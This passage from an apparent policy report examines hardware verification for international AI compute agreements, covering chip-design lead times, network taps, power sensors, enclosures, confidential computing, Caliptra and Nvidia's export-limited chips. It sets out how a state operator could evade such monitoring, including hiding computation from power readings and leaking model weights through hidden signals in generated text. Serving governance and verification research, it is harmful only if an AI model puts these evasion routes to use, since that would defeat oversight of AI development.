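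Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million leading AI chips in 2026 and has traced most of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has matched only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

Even a small part of this stock can perform very large computations. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order of 2023. Those 100,000 chips equal about 0.5% of the number Epoch AI counted.

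Old chips fall out of frontier use because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. A government trying to evade a treaty might be willing to pay more to keep using the old ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider states that would spend billions of dollars on evasion, and warn against assuming that a method is unavailable to such states just because AI companies avoid it to save money.

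Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Verification circuits in new chips would help keep the number of hidden chips from growing, but inspectors would still have to find the old ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates range from 18 months to 12 years, largely because their authors count different things.

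Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that new chips with stronger security would take 2 to 5 years, including the time to saturate the stock. This is shorter than Petrie and Aarne's range, partly because they assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also define replacement less strictly, counting the stock as saturated once new chips provide a large fraction of computing power, while Petrie and Aarne require that the old chips no longer matter for frontier development. Scher and Thiergart say reaching that large fraction takes over a year. If total computing power doubles every 10 months, new chips would provide half of it after 10 months.

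*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that the technical work by the leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years. This range doesn't include the time needed to replace old chips. The practitioner's figure of more than two years for a die change also covers only the time until the new chip ships.

These estimates are much closer when they all include the time to replace existing chips. Adding Petrie and Aarne's 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacement to the CNAS range gives 4.2 to 7.9 years, and adding it to the practitioner's two years gives at least 4.7. Both fit within 3.7 to 7.9 years. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

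The security level accounts for most of the remaining difference. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Evidence of tampering may be enough against a covert adversary, but the chip has to withstand the attack of an open one. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* attributes to CNAS an estimate of 4 to 8 years for full tamper-proofing, presumably for the openly adversarial case. The essay subtracts about a year for progress since that estimate and adds 3 to 5 years for replacing the chips in major data centers, which gives 6 to 12 years from early 2026. It estimates 3 to 8 years for retrofitted devices that only show evidence of tampering.

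### Lead times for the other placements

Placing verification outside the AI chip can avoid some of this wait. The table gives estimates for each placement, with the silicon figures for comparison.

| Placement | Estimated time | Must old chips leave use first? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips in declared data centers | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | No |
| Simple firmware change | One to two months (practitioner) | No, if the chips have the necessary circuits |
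| Firmware that enforces operating licenses | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) | No, with the same condition |
| Small controller on a new board | A few months (practitioner) | Yes, unless technicians can also fit it to old boards |
| Sensors for power use or network traffic | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) | No |
| Checking processor and enclosure around existing chips | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart); 2–4 years if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) | No |
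| New circuit in the AI chip | More than 2 years to ship (practitioner); 3.7–7.9 years including replacement (Petrie and Aarne) | Yes |

Time estimates for firmware vary the most because they cover very different jobs. Nvidia could release a simple change within weeks, and operators could then install it on millions of chips. A license that has to withstand attack takes much longer to develop. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2 to 4 years for an easily integrated flexHEG applies to both firmware and retrofitted hardware, because developers would have to build and test the checking system either way.

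For attached devices, manufacturing causes most of the delay, rather than the chip-design cycle. Scher and Thiergart expect a separate processor and enclosure to take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. The processor can be much slower and simpler than an AI chip, so more factories can make it.

Changes to boards can also be slow. Nvidia designed a new server rack, Kyber, to connect more Rubin Ultra chips than its current rack can hold. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on the rack's midplane, a large circuit board that links its parts. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that the company said its roadmap was intact but did not address the Kyber rumor. A midplane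 that carries a whole rack's traffic is far more demanding than a small controller, but a device that intercepts that traffic could have similar problems.

### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI tools already speed up parts of chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) collects claims from the companies that sell these tools. Cadence reports up to 10 times higher productivity on selected design and testing work, and says that one testing loop fell from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys reports producing tested circuit code up to 50 times faster in one demonstration.

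A 50-fold gain on one task makes much less difference to a whole project. Wang divides a project into stages and calculates the new total time as a fraction of the old:

h + Σ (w<sub>i</sub> ÷ s<sub>i</sub>)

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the share of the original time that a stage took, s<sub>i</sub> is how many times faster it becomes, and h is the extra time for managing and checking the new process. For a chip that goes all the way to tested silicon, Wang's middle scenario uses these values, with h at 3%:

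| Stage | Share of original time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit code | 15% | 4 |
| Design testing and debugging | 35% | 2 |
| Layout and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03 |
| Testing of the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 |

The project becomes 14% shorter in Wang's cautious scenario, 32% shorter in the middle one and 50% shorter in the most optimistic one. A three-year project would then take about 31, 24 or 18 months, respectively. Wang's inputs are hypothetical, not measured.

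AI is improving so quickly that design work could speed up much more than this. But even if the first three stages took no time, the last two would, at their current speed, still take 30% of the original schedule, or about 11 months of a three-year project.

The three to four months of fabrication are hard to shorten because each wafer must go through a long sequence of physical steps. Wang notes that software from Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys has made some calculations for masks 40 to 60 times faster, but it does not make the lithography machines print any faster. Some AI tools for running factories raise equipment throughput by 3–5%, but a particular chip may not be finished any sooner.

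Getting the chip right the first time may save the most time, since each extra trip through the fab adds months. AI tools that found more faults before tape-out could prevent some of those trips. Wang warns that an AI system can misunderstand a requirement and then write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. That would be especially dangerous for a security circuit, which might leak its keys despite passing every test.

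Faster design would also let Nvidia keep a chip open to changes for longer, so a small circuit proposed in mid-2027 might still reach Feynman. Faster design would not speed up the replacement of old chips, which depends on how many new ones the fabs and packaging lines can make.

### If dangerous AI comes first

Some leaders of AI companies expect extremely capable AI before 2030. At the recent growth rate, if every new AI chip had a verification circuit from the end of 2028, when Nvidia's Feynman chips should be on sale, 44% of computing power would still be unverifiable at the end of 2029 and 19% at the end of 2030. If only Nvidia took part, the figures would be 63% and 47%. These figures are optimistic because they depend on Nvidia putting the circuit in the first Feynman chips and switching all its production to them immediately.

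If those forecasts are right, verification before 2030 shouldn't rely mainly on new chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* similarly suggests using retrofitted devices and occasional inspections until tamper-proof chips can replace the old ones.

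CNAS argues for starting on silicon anyway, because a circuit can go into chips before anyone decides to use it, and governments could then respond quickly to new threats. If all designers included the circuit from the end of 2028 and governments reached an agreement three years later, about 8% of computing power would lack the circuit on the day they signed. If designers started work only on that day, the wait would end in late 2035 at the earliest, based on Petrie and Aarne's range.

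Waiting could also make the designers harder to coordinate. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* notes that China's chip industry may catch up before the mechanisms are ready, which would weaken the leverage of the countries that now control the supply chain. In the model, a larger Chinese share outside the scheme lowers *p* and so permanently raises the floor.

The designers of an unused circuit have to decide what it can measure before they know what a treaty will require. Potential cheaters would also have years to study the circuit. If they found a flaw that firmware could not fix, the wait for new chips would begin again.

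## Verification hardware attached to existing chips

Data center owners can fit verification hardware to servers that are already running, so they don't have to wait for new chips. An attached device has to infer what a chip is doing from the data it exchanges or the electricity it uses. The device's accuracy and cost depend largely on where it is attached.

### A replacement network card

Network cards connect the chips in AI servers to the rest of the data center. Petrie and Aarne consider these cards the most promising part for outsiders to replace. Data already passes through them, and modern cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks.

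A card that reads this traffic could help establish how many operations went into a model, even if thousands of chips worked on it. Petrie and Aarne describe one way to count them:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each card starts a count at zero.
2. Each card counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When a chip sends data, its card attaches a list of the counts it holds for every chip that contributed.
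4. The receiving card adds any missing chips to its own list. If a chip is on both lists, the card keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate count for each chip avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A's card would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A list of separate counts for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

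An operator could still split one big training run into several small ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the card record a fingerprint of all data from outside, and accept large amounts only if an auditor has checked the data or first saw it months earlier. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take over two years.

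The main weakness is that much of the traffic never reaches the card. Nearby chips exchange data over NVLink, which on an H100 can carry about seven times as much as the connection to the card. The card could fill some of this gap by reading the chip's memory, though a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it reads. The card also needs a source for the operation count, such as the chip's own counters, code or power use.

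A card that only handles network traffic needs little from Nvidia beyond interface documents. A card that reads memory needs more help. Nvidia supports direct memory access by other companies' devices, but in early 2025 its confidential computing mode blocked such access, so Nvidia might have to change that mode. The large cloud companies would have to cooperate too, because many have built their own network hardware and would find it costly to replace.

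Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler device that limits how much data can leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could keep their fast links to each other but have only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough to send text answers to users, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. Training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective.

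### Network taps and a trusted cluster

A network tap copies traffic for later checking. The cheapest place for one is the edge of the data center, where a small number of fiber links carry all instructions in and all results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device in this position that neither side has to trust completely.

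The device first rewrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its exact timing and some of the numbers in its header. The operator and the inspecting party both contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can choose them. The device then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the message's contents and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. A glass splitter on the fiber carrying the hashes gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking.

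Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the original data into a trusted cluster, which reruns the work. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator, however large the data center is.

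Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting party supply and secure the trusted cluster's computers while the operator controls what information leaves the building. The choice of chips is less clear. Reruns match the original results best on the same kind of chip, but a Chinese inspector may not trust an Nvidia chip in the trusted cluster any more than one in the data center. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip on other hardware costs roughly 10,000 times as much as running it. The operator could instead convert the code to run on chips that the inspectors trust, and the inspectors would accept approximate matches.

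Accepting approximate matches leaves room to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that AI-generated text could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of a word) without failing the check. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and the leak would shrink if reruns matched exactly. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

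An edge tap also can't stop an operator from doing secret work inside the building. It makes it hard to get a large model out, but not a short answer to a research question.

Internal taps, placed on the links between chips, could detect the secret work itself, but they cost much more than edge taps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that edge taps cost under 0.01% of a data center's up-front cost and internal optical taps roughly 0.2–1.5%. Internal taps would probably record random samples, because there is too much traffic to capture in full.

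Taps at the edge of the data center need no help from Nvidia, but taps inside it may, depending on the cable. A simple splitter can divide the light in many optical fibers, but the short links within a rack are usually copper, and tapping copper requires electronics that read and resend the signal. Either the switch maker, which is Nvidia for NVLink switches, or a company that makes signal boosters would have to add an output for the copied data. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. Internal taps are also useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys.

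### Power sensors

A power sensor can help determine how much computing a chip did and what kind it was. The amount is harder to determine than the kind.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could miss. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared work efficiently and spend the energy saved on something else. As a share of the chip's capacity, the energy budget leaves room for hidden work of up to

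h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) ÷ r<sub>hidden</sub> + E ÷ (r<sub>hidden</sub> × C)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation. r<sub>hidden</sub> is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation, E is the uncertainty about energy used for anything besides computing, and C is the number of operations the chip could perform in the period.

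The hidden work must also fit into the time left over, which limits it to s × (1 − h), where s is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared work's. The lower of the two limits applies. Nvidia's A100 runs one common low-precision format twice as fast as another, so an operator who declares a chip half busy could have time for a full chip's worth of hidden operations.

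Kimpson and colleagues estimated from measurements on A100s that a chip could hide computation equal to at most 116% of its declared capacity, which means that power readings alone would rule out very little hidden work. They also found a way to hide at least 41%. The upper bound fell to 5.9% when they assumed several further restrictions, including that inspectors could rerun the declared work under known operating conditions. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5.9% is still equivalent to 5,900 chips.

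Researchers have had more success identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier told training apart from inference (using a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Its accuracy fell on some disguised training, but a second test recovered most of the loss.

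*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that needs no examples of cheating. It learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything that looks different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

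The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need to combine readings or set a stricter threshold. The test used one chip and a very small model. Kimpson also found that an operator who ran some training while inspectors recorded the permitted work could make the detector miss later training without raising more alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise those recordings. They would also have to repeat them on several days, because a detector that relied on a recording from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary inference from other days.

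Power sensors need the least help from the chip designer, because a probe can clamp around the supply cable. Nvidia could make the readings easier to interpret by publishing how much power typical jobs should use. It could also warn inspectors before releasing firmware that changes the chip's power use, since an unexpected change might set off alarms.

### Enclosures and guards

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether anyone has opened a server or disconnected a device. It does not show what the chips compute, but the other devices are much less useful if an owner can secretly remove them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years.

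Stronger enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors, for example with a conductive mesh that detects drilling. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. They knew of no publicly reported break of any of the four, but they think a national government could probably defeat even today's best enclosures.

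Large enclosures are awkward because the hardware inside them needs frequent repair. When Meta trained Llama 3, hardware failed about once per 50,000 chip-hours, according to figures that Cankaya and colleagues cite. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about once a month, and an eight-chip server about every nine months. The owner would need Nvidia or the server builder to agree on who may open the enclosure and to keep honoring the warranty on equipment that their technicians can't freely inspect.

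Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that seals won't be enough between rival governments. His proposed system adds cameras and possibly guards, and each side relies only on processors made in its own country. His design targets are to use off-the-shelf parts, deploy the system in weeks or months, and keep its cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1%. Petrie and Aarne allow one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure alone.

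### What people have built

Power sensing is the most developed of these methods. The early flexHEG prototype from November 2024 measured power at high resolution. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study of the wider flexHEG design. Kimpson used an H200 and sensing equipment that the engineering company Amodo Design provided, with support from MATS, a research training program.

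Network taps for verification are less developed, although the components exist. The German stock exchange uses taps to record trades, and other researchers have built devices that rewrite message headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues had only simulated their complete design, at about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

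None of these tests took place in a working AI data center. As the next step, Cankaya recommends a pilot on equipment that only runs finished models, which would be simpler than monitoring training.

### Does silicon cost the most?

The table compares the four placements for a large designer such as Nvidia. It uses the earlier worked example for silicon and assumes that a complete data center costs $50,000 per chip. The up-front figure for attached devices is based on Petrie and Aarne's estimates for a network-card system with an enclosure, which total 42 to 92 person-years, at $500,000 per person-year.

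| Placement | Up-front cost | Cost per chip | Running cost | Cost of delay | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New circuit in the AI chip | $5–20 million for the processor; $430 million as a deliberate overestimate | About $100 to design and make, using the overestimate; up to $300 in lost computing power | About $25 per chip a year for electricity | About $800 per chip if the launch slips three months | Chip designer, foundry and perhaps circuit suppliers |
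| Attached devices | $21–46 million for the network-card system | Under $5 for edge taps; $100–750 for internal taps; no public figure for cards, sensors or enclosures | No public figure for guards and trusted clusters | No effect on chip launches; about $48 per chip for each day offline, at an assumed $2 an hour | Data center owner and device maker; chip designer for the strongest versions |
| Firmware | No public figure | Close to zero after development | No public figure | No public figure | Chip designer and data center owner |
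| On-site inspectors | No public figure | No added hardware | No public figure | None for chip launches | Data center owner |

For chips already in use, building verification into the silicon is by far the most expensive option, because the owner would have to replace the whole chip. Baker and colleagues give the example of four million H100s, which would cost $120 billion to replace at $30,000 each. The most expensive internal taps in the table would cost $3 billion for the same number of chips.

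For new chips, the answer depends on volume. Silicon has a higher up-front cost, but the designer can spread it over every chip sold. It becomes cheaper than an attached device after

(F<sub>silicon</sub> − F<sub>device</sub>) ÷ (c<sub>device</sub> − c<sub>silicon</sub>)

chips, where F is the up-front cost and c is the cost that recurs with every chip. Suppose that silicon costs $400 million more up front and then $426 per chip in lost computing power and five years of electricity. Compared with a $750 tap, it would break even after about 1.2 million chips. Compared with a $400 tap, it would never break even.

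If Nvidia can fit the circuit in without giving up any computing units, the recurring cost of silicon falls to about $136, including $10 for chip area. Silicon would then become cheaper than even a $300 tap after about 2.4 million chips, a volume that Nvidia could reach but a designer that sells 100,000 chips could not. Edge taps remain much cheaper than either, though they reveal far less.

Inspectors can also be inexpensive at large sites. If ten people at $200,000 a year each watched a site with 100,000 chips, they would cost $20 per chip per year, slightly less than the silicon unit's electricity. At a site with 5,000 chips, the same team would cost $400 per chip per year. Scher and Thiergart think a treaty might have to cover sites that small, because many of them could be used together for one training run. Attached devices also need some of these people as guards, so the cost of guarding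 should count toward both the devices and the inspectors.

Building verification into silicon doesn't necessarily require more companies to agree than attaching devices to existing chips. Nvidia alone supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, while attaching devices to 71% of it would require the consent of five data center owners. But Nvidia and TSMC are much harder to replace than a company that makes taps. If one tap maker refuses, a government can hire another or build the device itself. Firmware changes also depend on a company that is hard to replace, although other companies make some of the components around an AI chip and could change the firmware on those without Nvidia.

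Attached devices are the better choice when governments need to cover chips already sold, or when neither side trusts the other's chip designers. Both sides can vet a simple tap or sensor separately from the AI chip, and replace it if someone finds a flaw. Engineers could also adapt the same designs for Huawei's chips.

Attached devices are easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip, and there would be many to look after. Baker and colleagues think that keeping errors small might take one device per chip. That would mean about 20 million devices for the world's leading AI chips, compared with 2.5 million at one per eight-chip server. Installation might be affordable. At half an hour per server and $100 an hour, labor would cost about $6 per chip. Manufacturing millions of devices that both sides accept, and making sure that nobody removes them, would be much harder.

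## Security features and limits that chip designers have already built in

Chip designers have already changed their chips for purposes close to verification. Nvidia added confidential computing to its data-center GPUs and joined AMD, Google and Microsoft in designing a shared root of trust called Caliptra. Nvidia has also slowed some of its chips to comply with US export rules or to deter cryptocurrency miners. The slowed chips took months to reach customers, while Caliptra took years.

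### Confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs

Confidential computing lets a company rent GPUs without having to trust the cloud provider not to look at its data or model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on a server with an Intel processor and eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The processor keeps the customer's program in encrypted memory that the provider's own software can't read. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The processor and GPU also produce attestations, and the GPU releases the session keys only if the attestations are valid.

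Nvidia has protected more of the system with each generation. The H100, from the Hopper generation, encrypts its link to the CPU but not its NVLink connections to other GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well. The Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, extends the protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs at once. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* calls this the first such protection to cover a whole rack. AMD now offers similar features on its MI455X, including optional encryption between GPUs.

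Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 with circuits for confidential computing, but didn't release the accompanying software for general use until April 2024. By 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud offered H100 machines with the feature to all customers, according to *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025).

StorageReview attributes the demand to businesses and AI labs that run their own models on shared machines. VentureBeat similarly says that customers can check a cloud provider cryptographically instead of relying on a contract. The provider is both the buyer of the chips and the party being checked, and it accepts this because the feature attracts customers.

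Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown by running the same jobs on one server with the protection on and off. A trained model ran about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with standard software. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower.

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from how the processor sends work to the GPU. Each submission normally takes 3.45 microseconds, but it takes 15.7 with the protection on because it crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid's test program made 181 submissions for each step of text generation, so the extra time came to about 2.2 milliseconds per step, more than half of the total 3.7-millisecond slowdown. When they bundled each step into a single submission, it took only 4% longer with the protection on.

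Bundling doesn't help much with training, where the loss comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange over NVLink. Losing 10–13% of the training speed of a $30,000 chip is worth $3,000–3,900, at least ten times the $300 that a new verification unit might cost by taking up 1% of the chip. A rule that made companies train with confidential computing switched on could therefore cost them more than a rule requiring the new unit. However, a verification scheme might need only the attestations, not encryption on every link.

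Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss on a single H100 in Google's cloud. A small model's output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, or 15%, and a larger model's fell from 994 to 820, or 17%. (They report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.) They did not trace the cause, so the difference from the B200 results could just as well come from the software as from the chip. NVIDIA says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that customers can protect a model without changing any code. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that customers who leave the software unchanged may lose speed.

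Confidential computing already gives a verification scheme attestation and a private space for running agreed tests, but several things are still missing:

- The operator chooses whether to switch the protection on, and on which servers.
- The attestation covers what loaded at launch. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem to work out which code, model and data a chip then used, if the operator tries to disguise them.
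- In protected mode, Nvidia disables detailed performance tracing and restricts precise timers, because they could leak secrets. An inspector who wanted to count operations would need Nvidia to add a way of reporting totals without exposing the details.
- A rack contains dozens of chips that each attest separately. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia listed the difficulty of binding these parts into one trusted system, so that an attacker can't pass along answers from a chip somewhere else. The same talk covered the use of attestation in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for chip owners.

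Nvidia could probably solve the last two problems partly in firmware. The first problem needs a rule or an inspector, because no change to the chip can make an operator use a particular server.

### Caliptra, a root of trust shared by competitors

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra on October 18, 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that any company can copy into its own chip. It is the nearest precedent for a common verification block because competitors agreed on one security circuit and published it.

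The pressure for a common root of trust came from customers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, Microsoft and Google wanted different roots of trust in the chips they designed and bought, and AMD tried to get them to agree on one. A presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, called the variety of existing designs a "massive drain" on cloud operations. SemiAnalysis expected both companies to require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought, so a supplier that refused would risk losing two of the world's largest buyers.

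The founders also gave up little competitive advantage by sharing the design. An AMD security director told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra was "not a story of differentiation". The founders kept the scope narrow, at first leaving firmware updates and recovery to each company's own circuits. According to the specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts the project, a minimal design is easier for companies to agree on and quicker to adopt.

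Caliptra is small even after later additions. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, puts the full version at about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for encryption and for storing and moving keys. CHIPS Alliance puts the area at about a quarter of a square millimeter, or 0.03% of the largest die. The earlier allowance for a flexHEG's guarantee processor and NVLink encryption was 1%, more than thirty times as much. The companies' agreement on Caliptra is therefore only modest evidence that they would agree on a flexHEG, which would take more space and connect to much more of the chip.

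Anyone can use Caliptra or contribute to it, but the founders control it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) says that the four founding companies make up the technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so it takes two companies to block a change. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, among the core members, but Huawei has no vote on the committee, and a treaty partner would probably want one.

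The firmware rules might suit a treaty better. Caliptra can require both the manufacturer and the chip's owner to sign an update, so neither can change the code alone. SemiAnalysis reports that Caliptra's founders also forbid private versions of the firmware. Designers could extend the signature requirement by giving a foreign government its own key, although the founders did not plan for that.

Caliptra's design is open, which makes it easier to trust than the finished chip. Bryankel says that independent firms check the circuits mathematically and that the project publishes its tests. But the specification leaves each chip designer to protect against physical attack and to fit the circuit to a particular fab's process. It also excludes attacks in which someone opens the package or strips away layers of the chip, and a government that owned the chip would have the resources for such attacks.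 Another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to confirm that a scan of a finished chip matches the published design.

Caliptra's schedule slipped by about two years. According to SemiAnalysis, Google and Microsoft were aiming in 2022 to have it in their own chips in 2024. The founders finished version 1.0 in early 2024, about 16 months after the announcement, but that April Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that chips containing it would start to appear in 2026. The two years from finished design to first chips fit the practitioner's estimate that any change to the die takes more than two years.

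It is unclear which AI chips contain Caliptra, if any. The specification lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips, but names no AI chip. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into a chip that manages servers. AMD describes a root of trust in the MI455X without calling it Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced Caliptra talks for October 2026, with speakers from companies including AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not mention any AI chip on sale that contains Caliptra. Nvidia already has its own root of trust, so it has less to gain from adopting Caliptra than a company without one.

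OpenTitan, another open root of trust, took even longer. Google and its partners launched the project in 2019, and the resulting chip was shipping in Dell Chromebooks by March 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026), which cites Google's Open Source Blog. A company that acts alone can avoid the negotiations. Kelly says Microsoft put a separate key-storage chip of its own design into all new Azure servers in 2025.

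If a common verification block followed Caliptra's schedule, the first chips would appear a little over three to four years after the announcement. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, by Petrie and Aarne's figures, for a total of about six to eight years. A project announced in December 2026 would start to cover most frontier computing sometime between late 2032 and late 2034.

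### Chips that Nvidia slowed on purpose

Designers can limit a finished chip without redesigning it. They can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable some of its circuits, or set a limit in its firmware. They routinely do this to sell one die as several products, and Nvidia did the same when the US restricted its sales to China.

In late August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk. The public rule, issued on October 7, covered powerful chips whose links to other chips could carry 600 gigabytes per second or more, the speed of the A100's links. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, left the computing speed unchanged and called the result the A800. It confirmed the new chip in early November and said that production had started in the third quarter.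 The H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, followed in March 2023.

A year after the first rule, on October 17, 2023, the US restricted computing speed directly. The new rule used a measure called total processing performance:

trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion and scores 2,368, just below one of the rule's thresholds of 2,400.

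The rule also limited performance per square millimeter of die, to stop companies from getting around it with many small chips. The H20 keeps the H100's large die, about 814 square millimeters, so its score is 2.9 per square millimeter, below the relevant limit of 3.2. The rule no longer restricted link speed, so Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes per second.

Details of the H20 were public by November 2023, but server makers had trouble integrating it. Chinese distributors were taking orders by about February 2024, and larger deliveries began in the second quarter, at least six months after the rule. Even a product based on an existing die can be delayed when other companies have to build servers around it. The H20 still earned Nvidia $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025, the month the US began requiring a license for it too. Chinese officials later questioned Nvidia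 about possible hidden controls in the chip.

Nvidia slowed chips for a purely commercial reason in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any. In February, the company announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would run at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining. The card went on sale a week later, but Nvidia has not said when it decided to add the limit, so the lead time is unknown. In May, Nvidia announced that it would add the limit to new versions of three cards that had been on sale without it, the oldest since September 2020. The company sold a separate line of products for miners.

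The mining limit is closer to verification than the export limits are, because the card had to detect what it was computing. It was also much weaker. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and the driver software checked one another, but within a month the company accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some machines. By May 2022, mining software could restore full speed on most of the limited cards. A government evading a treaty would have far more resources than the people who broke the limit to earn money from mining. A permanent cut in link speed should be harder to undo, but an inspector can't use it to learn how a chip is being used.

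### How much revenue explains

The table compares the cases. The times run from the rule or public announcement, because the companies don't publish the dates of their internal decisions.

| Case | Change to the chip | Time | Who bore the cost | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
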